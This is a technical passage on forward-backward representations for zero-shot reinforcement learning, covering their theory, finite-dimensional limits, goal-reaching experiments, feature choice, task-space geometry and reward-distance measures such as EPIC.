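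**Keeping B orthonormal.** The two conditions do not determine F and B uniquely, because F can undo any invertible matrix applied to B. For example, doubling B and halving F leaves every prediction the same if F adjusts for the new scale of its input z. Touati and Ollivier therefore penalize the difference between E_ρ[BBᵀ] and the identity matrix, which keeps the components of B at the same scale and uncorrelated over the data. The space can still rotate freely, so a single coordinate of a task vector has no fixed meaning across training runs.

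When actions are continuous, such as the torques a robot applies to its joints, it can't score every action. Touati and colleagues trained a separate policy network that takes s and z and outputs an action a, adjusting the network to increase F(s, a, z)ᵀz. Such a network tends to find actions whose scores are mistakenly high, so they trained two versions of F, used the lower prediction, and added a little noise to the actions. These are all standard techniques from the TD3 algorithm.

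The d components of F can evaluate π_z on many rewards, but the policy uses only its score on its own reward, F(s, a, z)ᵀz. Touati and colleagues also added a second loss for this score alone, and report that it made only a modest difference.

### Successor features with learned features

Universal successor features, the method of Borsa and colleagues, select actions with a formula of the same form, but they need d features f(s) from outside, chosen by hand or by another learning method. A new reward gets its task vector w by linear regression, as the weights for which f(s)ᵀw comes closest to r(s) over the data:

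w = (E_ρ[ffᵀ])⁻¹ E_ρ[r f].

The forward-backward representation learns B together with F, and its task vector is the average E_ρ[rB], without the inverse matrix used in regression. This average measures how strongly the reward overlaps with each component of B, whereas regression finds how much of each feature to add to build the reward. For example, if two equally common states have B(1) = (1, 1) and B(2) = (0, 1), and the reward is 2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, the average is ½ × 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1). Regression on the same features gives (2, 0), because twice the first component reproduces the reward exactly.

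The two vectors are related by z_r = (Cov B)w, where Cov B = E_ρ[BBᵀ]. If B is orthonormal, Cov B is the identity and z_r = w.

F also consists of successor features. For any features f, multiplying the second condition by f(s₊)ρ(s₊) and summing over outcomes gives E_ρ[fBᵀ]F(s, a, z) on the left and, by definition, the successor features of f under π_z on the right. If f = (Cov B)⁻¹B, the matrix E_ρ[fBᵀ] is (Cov B)⁻¹ Cov B, the identity, so F gives the successor features of (Cov B)⁻¹B. In the two-state world, Cov B is half the identity, so f(1) = (2, 0). An agent that stays in state 1 forever spends a discounted time of 2 there, so its successor features are (4, 0), as in the table.

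A trained forward-backward model can therefore supply both halves of a successor-feature model, but Touati and colleagues stress that the reverse does not hold. If the features f are zero everywhere, successor features that are also zero satisfy the successor-feature equations, so f needs its own training objective. An agent always spends time in some state, so F = B = 0 does not satisfy the forward-backward condition, and B needs no separate objective.

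A poor objective for f can make planning impossible even when f describes the state well. In a maze, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct positions can succeed by keeping the coordinates x and y. But a weighted sum of x and y gives more reward the further the agent goes in one direction, so it cannot peak at a goal in the middle of a room. Di Ventura and colleagues add that errors in the two stages can compound, because features learned with one objective may not suit the prediction task that follows. They describe a newer method, TD-JEPA, that reduces this mismatch by learning the features and a predictor of their future sums with one loss.

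Rewards are still restricted even when a method does not need supplied features. When d is finite, both methods guarantee exact optimality only for rewards that are weighted sums of their d features.

### The future in F, the past in B

Exact factorisation is out of reach in most environments, so it is useful to know what F and B represent after imperfect training. Theorem 13 of Touati and Ollivier answers this for one fixed z. It assumes that the data cover every state and action, that the networks are flexible enough to make any small change to F or B, and that the squared error between FᵀB and M_z/ρ cannot be improved by such a change to first order. Then

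- (Cov B)F(s, a, z) equals the successor features of B, the expected discounted sum of B over the states the agent will visit
- (Cov F)B(s₊) equals the predecessor features of F, the corresponding discounted sum of F over the situations that lead to s₊, weighted by how common they are in the data and divided by ρ(s₊).

The proof is the usual argument for linear regression. Hold B and the start (s, a) fixed. The model then approximates the density of future visits as a weighted sum of the components of B, and F(s, a, z) contains the weights. At the best weights, the remaining error is uncorrelated with every component of B:

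E_ρ[ B(s₊)( F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₊) − M_z(s, a, s₊)/ρ(s₊) ) ] = 0.

Moving the second part to the other side gives the first statement. The second statement follows in the same way, with F fixed and the outcome taking the place of the start. Two states therefore have similar F if they lead to similar futures under π_z, and similar B if the agent reaches them from similar places.

The F half carries over to the full method better than the B half, because F takes z as an input and can fit each policy separately. A single B is shared by all policies, even though the paths into a state change with the policy. At best, B can fit the predecessor features pooled over all the sampled task vectors.

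### Comparison with the intention-conditioned model

The task vector is a sum over states in Ghosh and colleagues' model and an average over data in the forward-backward model. If both models are exact and use the same coordinates, ψ(s) equals B(s)ρ(s), and the two vectors are the same. In practice, the average is easier to estimate, because a sample of stored states is enough.

The matrix T(z) imposes more structure than F does. For a given intention, the model's predictions are all linear functions of φ(s), and φ(s) is the same for all intentions. This makes φ a reusable description of a state, which was the purpose of the 2023 work. F combines state, action and task in one network, so it gives no such description, but it can represent policies that a product of φ and T with the same d could not.

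| | Universal successor features | Forward-backward | Intention-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome features | Supplied first | Learned with F | Learned with φ and T |
| Task vector | Regression of r on the features | Average of rB over data | Sum of rψ over states |
| Policy enters through | Successor features | F(s, a, z) | T(z) |
| Training needs actions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives an action directly | Yes | Yes | No |

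### Restricting B to chosen variables

A model that covers every possible reward must predict every detail of the future. But a designer often knows in advance that rewards will depend on only a few variables, such as the agent's position. Touati and Ollivier prove that B can then take only those variables, g, as input, with the same guarantee for all rewards that are functions of g. F still needs the full state, because details that never affect the reward may affect how the agent reaches rewarded states.

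In the video game Ms. Pacman, F received the last few screen images, and B received only the agent's coordinates (x, y). The model therefore had to account for the monsters, which end the episode when they catch the agent, but it didn't have to predict their positions. Any reward that depends only on the agent's position, such as a reward for a spot, region or pattern of positions on the screen, has a task vector in this space, but a reward for eating a particular pellet or luring a monster into a corner does not.

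Supplying x and y to B is much less restrictive than using them as the features in a successor-feature model. B is a network, so it can learn nonlinear functions of the coordinates, such as peaks, rings and boundaries, whereas the successor-feature model can represent only rewards that are linear in x and y.

### The goal-reaching experiments of 2021

Touati and Ollivier tested how well the model reaches single goals, a task on which they could compare it with agents trained specifically for that purpose. They used four environments, each with a small number of discrete actions.

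| Environment | Input to F | Input to B | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete maze, four rooms | Square on an 11 × 11 grid | Same | Return as a share of the optimum |
| Continuous maze, noisy moves | Position | Same | Success rate |
| FetchReach, a simulated robot arm | Joint positions and velocities | Position of the gripper | Success rate |
| Ms. Pacman | Four screen images | Agent's position | Success rate |

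The main baseline was a goal-conditioned version of DQN, a standard algorithm that learns Q-values with a neural network. It received the goal as an input and a reward of 1 for reaching it. The forward-backward agent was trained without rewards. To send it to a goal, the experimenters set z to B(goal). The average would also multiply this vector by ρ(goal), but that only rescales the reward, so the best policy stays the same.

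Touati and Ollivier trained the agents for 800 epochs of 1,000 gradient steps each, with three random seeds. The agents alternated between collecting data and learning. In the mazes, the forward-backward agent collected its data by moving at random. In the other two environments, it followed its current policy for a randomly drawn z, but took a random action one time in five. Touati and Ollivier tracked performance on 20 random goals during training. Afterwards they tested 1,000 random goals in the continuous maze and with the robot arm, and every goal in the remaining two environments.

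The forward-backward agent performed better as the dimension d increased, and at the best d it matched the goal-conditioned baseline in every environment. It also learned from as little experience as the baseline. In Ms. Pacman, DQN failed completely until Touati and Ollivier added hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts as successes at reaching wherever the agent ended up. Even with this addition, DQN learned more slowly than the forward-backward agent.

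The clearest failure was in the discrete maze with d = 25, where the agent often stopped next to its goal. The small model had spread the reward over neighbouring squares, but the test counted only the exact square as a success. With d = 75, the learned values peaked much more sharply.

Matching a specialist is a strong result for a model that had never received a goal-reaching reward, but the evidence is fairly thin. Touati and Ollivier published the success rates as plots, from three seeds. In Ms. Pacman, they trained the models with 50 and 100 dimensions for only 200 epochs, so the final scores reflect different amounts of training. A single goal is also the simplest kind of reward, and z = B(goal) does not test whether an average over many rewarded states selects the right policy. Their only evidence that the agent can handle combinations of goals and forbidden areas, which the trained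 baseline could not handle, is a set of example trajectories. In introducing their larger benchmark, Touati and colleagues described earlier testing of the method as limited to goal-reaching in a few environments with discrete actions.

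## Which reward functions a finite-dimensional space can distinguish

A task space with few dimensions can distinguish single goals, since two goals have different task vectors whenever B gives the two states different vectors. It can't distinguish all rewards spread over many states, because these vary in far more ways.

### Rewards that share a point

We number the three outcomes from the earlier example 1, 2 and 3, because B now names a map. Their vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A reward of 1 in states 1 and 2 and −1 in state 3 has the vector

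1·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) − 1·(1, 1) = (0, 0).

The zero vector also represents the reward function that is zero everywhere. Every action scores zero under this vector, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. With the softmax policy that Touati and Ollivier use, the agent chooses actions uniformly at random.

The map from rewards to vectors is linear and sends (1, 1, −1) to zero, so adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to a reward leaves its vector unchanged. For example, the rewards (2, 0, 1) and (3, 1, 0) differ by this pattern and share the vector (3, 1). With n states and d dimensions, at least n − d linearly independent patterns map to zero. For a million states and 100 dimensions, that is at least 999,900.

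A collision matters only if the two rewards have different optimal behaviour. Suppose an agent in state 1 must move to state 2 or state 3 and stay there, with γ = 0.5. Under the reward (2, 0, 1), state 3 is better, with a return of 3 against 2. Under (3, 1, 0), state 2 is better, with a return of 4 against 3. The agent gets the same vector in both cases, so it makes the same move and chooses the worse state in one of them.

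The forward-backward task vector, E_ρ[rB], is zero when r is uncorrelated with every component of B, in the sense that their average product is zero. Touati and Ollivier list as a limitation that their method treats any part of a reward that is uncorrelated with B as zero. This part depends on the data as well as on B. If the three states are equally common in the data, the reward (1, 1, −1) has a task vector of zero. If state 3 makes up half of the data and the other two a quarter each, the task vector of (1, 1, −1) is (−¼, −¼), and the reward with a task vector of zero is instead (2, 2, −1).

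### Acting on the nearest reward in the span

Any reward r is the sum of two parts. The first, r_B, lies in the span of B, meaning it is a weighted sum of the components of B. The second is uncorrelated with B. r_B is called the projection of r onto the span, and it is the reward in the span with the smallest average squared difference from r over the data. In the example, the span consists of all rewards whose value in state 3 equals the sum of their values in states 1 and 2. If the states are equally common, (2, 0, 1) and (3, 1, 0) both project to (5/3, −1/3, 4/3).

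Theorem 14 of Touati and Ollivier shows that the policy at z_r is optimal for r_B, so the agent acts as if r_B were the reward. The theorem takes B as fixed and assumes that the data cover every state and action. It also assumes that for each z, a sufficiently flexible F fits the successor measure as well as this B allows.

1. The difference r − r_B is uncorrelated with B, so r and r_B have the same task vector z_r.
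2. Since r_B lies in the span, it equals Bᵀw for some weights w, and therefore z_r = (Cov B)w.
3. At the best fit, (Cov B)F gives the successor features of B. The score F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r is the inner product of these features with w, which is the policy's Q-function for r_B.
4. The policy is therefore optimal for r_B, by the same argument as for an exact representation.

The loss on the true reward follows from this. Let ‖r − r_B‖∞ be the largest absolute difference between the two rewards at any state and action. Replacing one reward with the other changes the value of any fixed policy by at most ‖r − r_B‖∞/(1 − γ). This can make the chosen policy look better than it is and the best policy look worse, so the bound counts the change twice:

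V*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2‖r − r_B‖∞ / (1 − γ).

For the reward (3, 1, 0), the projection is off by 4/3 in every state. It ranks state 3 above state 2, so the agent goes to state 3 and loses 1 compared with the best choice. The bound allows a loss of up to 16/3. For (2, 0, 1), the projection is off by 1/3 in every state and the bound is 4/3, but the agent makes the right move and loses nothing.

The bound is loose partly because it treats the errors as if they never cancel. Touati and Ollivier also give a sharper version, which sums r − r_B along the paths that the best policy and the chosen policy take. With γ = 0.9, an error that alternates between +1 and −1 along a path has a discounted total of only about 0.53, compared with 10 for an error of +1 at every step. An agent can therefore ignore fine detail that averages out along its path much more safely than it can ignore a difference between whole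 regions.

### When the model itself is inaccurate

Theorem 14 assumes the best possible F. Theorem 8 of Touati and Ollivier instead covers any F and B that training may have produced. Suppose that, for every starting state and action, the absolute error of F(s, a, z_r)ᵀB(s₊) as an estimate of M/ρ averages at most ε over outcomes from the data. The policy at z_r then loses at most

3ε‖r‖∞ / (1 − γ).

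The agent's scores differ from the true Q-function of its own policy by at most δ = ε‖r‖∞. Because the policy is greedy with respect to these scores, they are the exact optimal Q-function of a reward that differs from r by at most 2δ. Optimal values change by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the change in reward, so the scores are within 2δ/(1 − γ) of the optimal Q-function for r. The policy's true Q-function is within δ of the scores, so it is within 3δ/(1 − γ) of the optimal Q-function for r.

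This guarantee requires a very accurate model. At γ = 0.99, the quantity M/ρ averages 100 over the data, since that is the total discounted time. An average error of 1% of this, or ε = 1, gives a bound of 300 for rewards between −1 and 1. No two policies can differ by more than 200 on such a reward, so this bound rules nothing out. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, ε would have to be at most 1/300. The theorem shows that the loss disappears as the model improves, but it is unlikely to give a useful guarantee for any particular trained model.

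Touati and Ollivier add two refinements. Theorem 9 shows that only errors at state-action pairs one step away from the optimal path matter. The optimal path isn't known until the task is specified, so training has to reduce the error everywhere. The second refinement applies to continuous spaces, where the agent's current state produces a spike in M. For rewards that change gradually from place to place, a smoothed spike is good enough, and the same bound holds with a different measure of error and a constant that also depends on how steep the reward is.

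### How many dimensions an exact space needs

An exact representation avoids these losses. In a finite environment with #S states and #A actions, Proposition 6 of Touati and Ollivier guarantees that one exists whenever d ≥ #S·#A. The construction uses one component of B for each outcome, as in the two-state world.

Zheng and colleagues proved in 2026 that this many dimensions are also necessary. Their proof uses the rank of a matrix, which is its number of linearly independent rows. For any policy, the successor measure over state-action pairs is the inverse of I − γP, up to a constant factor, so it has full rank, #S·#A. A matrix of inner products between d-dimensional vectors has rank at most d, so it can equal the successor measure only if d is at least #S·#A. If outcomes are states alone, the same reasoning gives one dimension per state, which is why two were enough in the two-state world.

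A continuous space has infinitely many outcomes, so no finite d is enough to represent every reward function exactly. Zheng and colleagues point out that larger networks can't remove this error, because even a network with unlimited capacity outputs vectors of d numbers, and the matrix of their inner products has rank at most d. They separately tested, in a three-state environment, whether training finds an exact representation when d is large enough.

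They also prove that if d is smaller than #S·#A, the error in the predicted optimal Q-values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. The proof takes a nonzero reward whose task vector is zero, such as (1, 1, −1). The model predicts 0 for every action, although the true optimal values are not all zero. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant multiplies the true values by the same constant but leaves the prediction at 0, so the error can exceed any limit.

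Zheng and colleagues' result is consistent with the bounds above. The projection of a vanishing reward is zero, so ‖r − r_B‖∞ equals ‖r‖∞, and Theorem 14 allows a loss of up to 2‖r‖∞/(1 − γ). Multiplying the reward by a thousand multiplies this bound by a thousand. Theorem 14 limits the loss relative to the size of the missing part of the reward, while Zheng and colleagues show that no fixed limit can hold for rewards of every size. Their result is also consistent with the theorem that the policy at z_r is optimal for every bounded reward, because that theorem assumes an exact representation, which a smaller d rules out.

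Zheng and colleagues measure errors in predicted values, while Theorem 14 bounds the return the agent loses. If a reward of 1,000 in every state has a zero vector, the predicted values are wrong by 1,000/(1 − γ), but the agent loses nothing, because every policy is equally good. For (1, 1, −1), the agent can lose return, because it can't tell state 2 from state 3. Zheng and colleagues therefore conclude only that the policy may not be optimal.

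### Single goals on a cycle

A designer who cares only about some rewards may need far fewer dimensions. Touati and Ollivier give the example of k states in a ring, where the agent can step back, stay or step forward. We write these actions as a = −1, 0 and 1. Two components are enough for the agent to reach every single goal by the shortest way, however large k is:

B(s) = ( cos(2πs/k), sin(2πs/k) )
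F(s, a, z) = ( cos(2π(s + a)/k), sin(2π(s + a)/k) ).

B puts the states at equal distances around a circle, like the hours on a clock. F is the position of the state that the action leads to, and it doesn't depend on z. For a goal g, the task vector is B(g), and the score of an action is

F(s, a, B(g))ᵀB(g) = cos( 2π(s + a − g)/k ).

This score is the cosine of the angle between the next state and the goal, which is largest for the action that brings the agent closest to the goal. On a clock with 12 states, if the agent is at 3 and its goal is 6, stepping forward scores cos 60° = 0.5, staying scores cos 90° = 0 and stepping back scores cos 120° = −0.5, so the agent steps forward. Once it reaches 6, staying scores 1 and a step in either direction scores about 0.87, so it stays. If it starts at 12, directly opposite the goal, both directions score the same, and both routes are equally short.

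This does not violate the lower bound, because the two maps don't reproduce the successor measure. For example, some of their inner products are negative, but an agent can't spend negative time in a state. The scores are wrong as values but rank the actions correctly, which is enough for a single goal but may not be for a sum of goals.

Touati and Ollivier extend the construction to n-dimensional grids whose opposite edges join, using one circle per dimension, so d = 2n. A 100 × 100 grid with five actions needs four components to represent single goals. Representing every reward on states exactly would need 10,000 components, and representing every reward on state-action pairs would need 50,000.

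Touati and Ollivier also describe a more general trick. If B gives every state a different vector, the task vector B(g) identifies the goal. F can then output B(g) for the best action towards g and −B(g) for all others, so the best action always has the highest score. It is typically enough for the vectors to have as many dimensions as the state space. However, F has to store the answer for each goal, like a lookup table, and they could not show that their training algorithm finds such a solution.

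The blurred goals in the maze experiment suggest that the learned features couldn't represent the rewards exactly at d = 25. The projection explains why the blurring was much weaker at d = 75. Suppose the maze has 121 equally common squares and the components of B are orthonormal. If a reward is 1 at a single goal square and 0 elsewhere, its projection has a height of d/121 at the goal, averaged over all possible goal squares. This is 21% for d = 25 and 62% for d = 75, whichever features the model has learned. The projection also has positive or negative values at other squares.

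Whether the projection spreads to nearby squares or to random ones depends on which features the model keeps. Touati and Ollivier expect the model to favour patterns that vary slowly across the environment, because these have the largest effect on long-run visits. They call this a reasonable preference when nothing is known about the rewards, but they have no rigorous proof that training produces it. For a single policy, the best d-dimensional approximation of the successor measure keeps its d strongest patterns. This argument no longer applies exactly in the full method, because many policies share one B.

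### The best features for a fixed number of dimensions

If d is too small to keep everything, it makes sense to keep the parts of the reward that affect decisions most. One long-standing proposal uses Laplacian eigenfunctions. For a reference policy with transition matrix P, such as the policy that collected the data, the Laplacian is Δ = I − γP. The proposal takes the eigenfunctions of Δ + Δ* with the smallest eigenvalues, where Δ* is the Laplacian of the time-reversed dynamics. These functions change as little as possible from one step to the next. B instead comes from approximating the successor measure, Δ⁻¹.

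Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derived the best features from the return they produce. The analysis asks which d features give the highest average return on a random new reward, without assuming that the reward lies in their span. It considers three kinds of reward:

- dense random rewards, with an independent Gaussian value for each state and action
- a single goal, drawn at random from the data
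- scattered rewards, with a random number of goals that have random weights, possibly negative.

The agent's objective includes a penalty for departing from the reference policy, equal to a temperature T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The mathematics is tractable because of the strong assumption that T is large, so the agent makes good actions only slightly more probable and bad ones only slightly less so. All the results neglect terms of order 1/T².

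Under this assumption, the quality of the agent's decisions depends on the advantage function. The advantage of an action is the amount by which its Q-value exceeds the average over the reference policy's actions in the same state. If A is the true advantage function and Â the agent's estimate of it, the gain over the reference policy is

( ‖A‖² − ‖Â − A‖² ) / ( 2T(1 − γ) ),

where ‖·‖² is the average square over the data. Ollivier concludes that the best features are the reward patterns that produce the largest advantages for their size.

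This criterion is easy to calculate on the 12-state ring if the reference policy steps forward or back at random, γ = 0.99 and the reward depends only on the state. If the reward forms a pattern of waves around the ring, the values form the same pattern, multiplied by a number. The second column below gives this number, which is the pattern's strength in the successor measure. The third column gives the size of the advantages relative to the reward.

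| Reward around the ring | Strength in M | Relative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 0 |
| One wave | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Two waves | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Three waves | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alternating between neighbours | 0.5 | 0 |

A low-rank approximation of M keeps the constant first, although a constant reward never affects a decision. The alternating pattern doesn't affect decisions either, because both neighbours of a state have the same reward. By Ollivier's criterion, the best two features are the sine and cosine of a single wave, the same pair that was enough to reach any single goal on the ring. The Laplacian, the approximation of M and Ollivier's criterion all put the patterns in the same order here, except for the constant.

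The Laplacian features and the best features differ in general. For deterministic environments and γ close to 1, Ollivier shows that the best features are the eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)* with the largest eigenvalues. The Laplacian proposal in effect uses (Δ + Δ*)⁻¹ instead. The two choices can agree if the dynamics are reversible, meaning that the agent makes each transition as often in one direction as in the other. Dynamics aren't reversible when speed is part of the state, since a running robot would have to reverse its velocity in a single action to go back to where it just was. B also differs from the best features, because it comes from a factorisation of Δ⁻¹ that doesn't add the time-reversed part.

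Slowly varying features are the best choice when γ is close to 1 and the agent looks far ahead. When γ is 0, however, only the immediate reward counts, so the agent needs to know how the reward differs between actions in the same state. Slowly varying features lose this fine detail first.

The best features are the same for single goals, scattered rewards and dense noise. The gain is a quadratic function of the reward, so its average depends only on the average correlations between rewards at different places. Single goals and dense noise have the same correlation pattern, in which rewards at different places are uncorrelated. Scattered rewards can add a constant part, which does not change the best features.

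Ollivier reports that B and Laplacian eigenfunctions did best on average among the features tested in the 2023 benchmark by Touati and colleagues, and suggests that this is because they came closest to the theoretical optimum. It is unclear how far the theory holds for an agent that departs a long way from the reference policy, as one usually must to solve a new task well. Ollivier's paper also gives no algorithm for learning the best features, and it assumes a linear projection of rewards, a restriction that nonlinear encoders avoid.

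Ollivier also proves that, for dense random rewards and for single goals, the average squared error in the Bellman equation is #S·#A − d for any d independent features. The predicted values satisfy the equation exactly for the projected reward, so the error is the part of the reward that the projection removed, and its average size depends only on how many dimensions are missing. Measuring this error on a sample of such rewards therefore can't show which d features to choose, even though some choices lead to much better decisions than others.

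### Which rewards to prepare for

Ollivier's *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (2025) drops the penalty for leaving the reference policy. It assumes a prior probability distribution over future rewards and looks for the features and policies with the highest average return under it. Several rewards share each task vector, so the agent needs one policy that does well on them on average. For a fixed policy, return is linear in the reward, so the best such policy is the one that is optimal for the probability-weighted average of those rewards.

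In the three-state example, suppose that (2, 0, 1) and (3, 1, 0) are the only possible rewards, and that the second is three times as likely as the first. Their weighted average is (2.75, 0.75, 0.25), so the agent should go to state 2. An agent using the projection, (5/3, −1/3, 4/3), would go to state 3 instead. The projection equals the average reward if the prior is white noise, meaning an independent Gaussian value in each state with a variance inversely proportional to how common the state is in the data. Ollivier proves this and concludes that successor-feature methods implicitly rely on a white-noise prior.

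A vector can generally identify a single goal exactly, provided that every state has its own vector and the agent knows the task is a single goal. The best policy then goes straight to that goal, regardless of the blurred projection of its reward. An agent using 25-dimensional vectors that stops beside its goal may therefore have a vector that identifies the right square. It stops short because its policy is suited to the projected reward, and many other reward functions have the same projection.

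This approach can also learn the features φ. For dense priors, the algorithm draws a task vector z, trains a policy on the reward φ(s)ᵀz, and estimates where that policy spends its time. It then adjusts φ to increase φ(s)ᵀz in those places, while limiting the scale of the features. Ollivier found that VISR, a 2019 method that aims for a diverse set of behaviours, does almost the same thing for a white-noise prior, apart from how it normalises φ and z.

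The same objective works for smooth rewards, which tend to be similar in neighbouring states, and for scattered goals. Training can mix several priors by switching between them at random. Ollivier argues that a mixture has the best chance of covering the tasks an agent will face, and warns that Gaussian priors on dense rewards tend to produce narrow features when used alone. Under the other paper's strong penalty, Gaussian rewards and single goals favoured the same features. Without the penalty, the gain is no longer a quadratic function of the reward, and preparing for one kind of reward need not prepare the agent for the other.

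## What distance and direction mean in the task space

If two rewards share a task vector, the agent behaves the same way for both. The two conditions that define a forward-backward representation don't fix the lengths and angles in the space, so on their own they don't justify treating nearby vectors as similar tasks and distant vectors as different ones.

### Many spaces with the same policies

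Take any invertible d × d matrix C. Replace B(s) with CB(s), and F(s, a, z) with (Cᵀ)⁻¹F(s, a, C⁻¹z). A task vector is an average of B, so z_r becomes Cz_r. The new score of an action is

F(s, a, z_r)ᵀC⁻¹Cz_r = F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r,

which is the old score. Touati and Ollivier conclude that the policies and Q-values stay the same for every reward.

The geometry can change a great deal. In the two-state world, where an agent in state 1 can stay or move permanently to state 2, B(1) = (1, 0) and B(2) = (0, 1) are at right angles. If C adds ten times the second component to the first, B(1) stays the same and B(2) becomes (10, 1), so the two vectors are now only about 6° apart. The agent acts exactly as before, and the two goals still call for opposite actions in state 1.

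Sums, straight lines and midpoints survive every such matrix, so they reflect something about the tasks. Raw distances and angles reflect the training run.

### What an orthonormal B fixes

If training makes the components of B exactly orthonormal, so that E_ρ[BBᵀ] = I, the projection of a reward onto the span of B is r_B(s) = B(s)ᵀz_r. For two rewards r and r′ this gives

z_r · z_r′ = z_rᵀ E_ρ[BBᵀ] z_r′ = E_ρ[ r_B(s) r′_B(s) ].

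The inner product of two task vectors is therefore the average product of their projected rewards over the data. The length of a vector is the root-mean-square of its projected reward, and the distance between two vectors is the root-mean-square difference between their projected rewards. The cosine of the angle between two vectors works like a correlation between their projected rewards, but without subtracting the means.

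In the two-state world with equal amounts of data, the orthonormal choice is B(1) = (√2, 0) and B(2) = (0, √2). A reward of 1 in state 1 and 3 in state 2 has the vector (0.71, 2.12). Its squared length is 5, the average of the squared rewards, 1 and 9.

The space can still be rotated or reflected, which changes the axes but not lengths or angles. For a single policy, Touati and Ollivier show how to remove this freedom by choosing the axes that make the covariance of F diagonal. These axes generally differ between policies, but all policies share one B, so this method can't fix the axes for every policy at once.

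In *CROSSBFM*, Do, Phuong and colleagues (2026) work with behavioural foundation models, which are policies pretrained without task rewards and steered by a task vector. They point out that repeating the training for a second robot produces a space with a similar shape, but the same coordinates stand for different behaviour. To solve this, they froze the space of one humanoid robot and trained an encoder that maps the movements of other robots into it.

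If B is not orthonormal, z_rᵀ(Cov B)⁻¹z_r′ gives the same average product, and its value does not change under any invertible C. This formula is safer for comparing vectors from a trained model, because a penalty makes B only approximately orthonormal.

Even the corrected geometry depends on how much of the data comes from each state. Consider one reward function that gives 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and another that gives 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 2. An agent in state 1 should leave under the first and stay under the second. With equal amounts of data from both states, the two reward vectors are 127° apart. If 99% of the data comes from state 1, where the rewards agree, the vectors are 23° apart, even though the environment and the best actions haven't changed.

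### Changes of reward that leave the best behaviour alone

**Positive scaling.** Multiplying a reward by a positive number moves its task vector along a ray from the origin. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that plain distance is a poor guide to whether two rewards rank policies alike. A reward and a large multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart and still rank all policies in the same order. A tiny multiple of the reward and the negative of that multiple are almost at the same point, but they rank the policies in opposite orders.

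Many implementations therefore rescale every task vector to lie on a sphere of radius √d. This is the typical length of B(s), since each of its d components has a mean square of 1. The squared distance between two rescaled vectors is 2d(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, so distance and angle each determine the other. The rescaled vector is enough to select the policy, but predicting the actual return requires the original length.

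**Adding a constant.** If the reward in every state rises by c, every policy's discounted return rises by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. (This assumes that the agent's actions don't affect how long the run lasts. In a game that ends when a monster catches the agent, a constant bonus rewards survival.) The task vector still moves by c·E_ρ[B], which usually changes its direction and length. In the two-state world, the tasks of being in state 1 and being in state 2 are 90° apart when the data are balanced. Adding 10 to both tasks' rewards in every state shrinks the angle to about 5°.

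Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact F takes the same value at z_r and at the vector of any reward νr + ξ with ν > 0. F describes where the agent goes, and scaling the reward by a positive number or adding a constant does not affect that. A network has to learn this invariance from data, and the model they trained in a small environment did not satisfy it exactly.

Adding a constant to a reward can make the agent choose the wrong state if B cannot represent the constant. In the earlier three-state example, where B(3) = B(1) + B(2) and the states are equally common, an agent in state 1 must move to state 2 or state 3 and stay there. The reward (−1, 1, 0) lies in the span of B, and the agent correctly chooses state 2. Adding 2 to every state's reward gives (1, 3, 2), and state 2 is still the better choice. But the projection of this reward onto the span of B is (1/3, 7/3, 8/3), so the agent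 goes to state 3. Subtracting the mean reward before computing the task vector makes the agent choose state 2 again here.

Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell identified a form of this, called potential-based shaping, that never changes the best policy. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s′, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that, once discounting is taken into account, each γΦ(s′) cancels against the −Φ(s′) of the following step. This leaves only −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't change. A constant bonus c is the special case in which Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere. Any other added term changes the best policies for some reward in some environment.

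A shaping term depends on the action, so B has to take the action as an input. The two-state world has three state-action pairs, namely staying in state 1, going from 1 to 2, and staying in state 2. The table lists their rewards in that order, for the case where the pairs are equally common, B has one component for each pair, and γ = 0.5.

| Reward | How it arises | Best action in state 1 | Angle to the first vector |
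|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | Original task | Go | 0° |
| (0, 0, 5) | Original times 5 | Go | 0° |
| (10, 10, 11) | Original plus 10 | Go | 52° |
| (0, 2, −1) | Original shaped with Φ(1) = 0, Φ(2) = 4 | Go | 117° |
| (2, 0, 3) | A different task | Stay | 34° |

For an agent in state 1, every policy has the same value under the shaped reward as under the original, yet the two vectors point in largely opposite directions. The only reward in the table whose optimal behaviour differs from the original's is closer to the original than the shifted or shaped version is.

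### Reward distances that ignore these changes

Researchers who learn reward functions from human data have a similar problem. They want to know whether a learned reward is close to the true one, and they don't want harmless differences to count. Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which first replaces each reward R with a standard version:

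C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ].

Here S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action. If shaping raises Φ(s), the first term falls by that amount and the −R(s, A, S′) term rises by the same amount. The other terms cancel the effect of Φ(s′) and of constants. EPIC then takes the correlation between the two standard versions and sets the distance to √((1 − correlation)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, shifting and positive scaling, and it is at most 1.

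A small EPIC distance guarantees a small loss from optimising one reward instead of the other, if the transitions used for the comparison cover those made by the best policy for each reward. The guarantee holds even in environments with different dynamics. The drawback is that EPIC evaluates the rewards on transitions that may be impossible, such as a jump from one end of a building to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises this because a learned reward can be badly wrong on transitions unlike its training data.

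A large EPIC distance between two rewards doesn't guarantee that a policy optimized for one will do poorly on the other. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies are then equally good, so optimizing one reward instead of another loses nothing, however much the two differ. EPIC can't account for this because it ignores the environment's dynamics.

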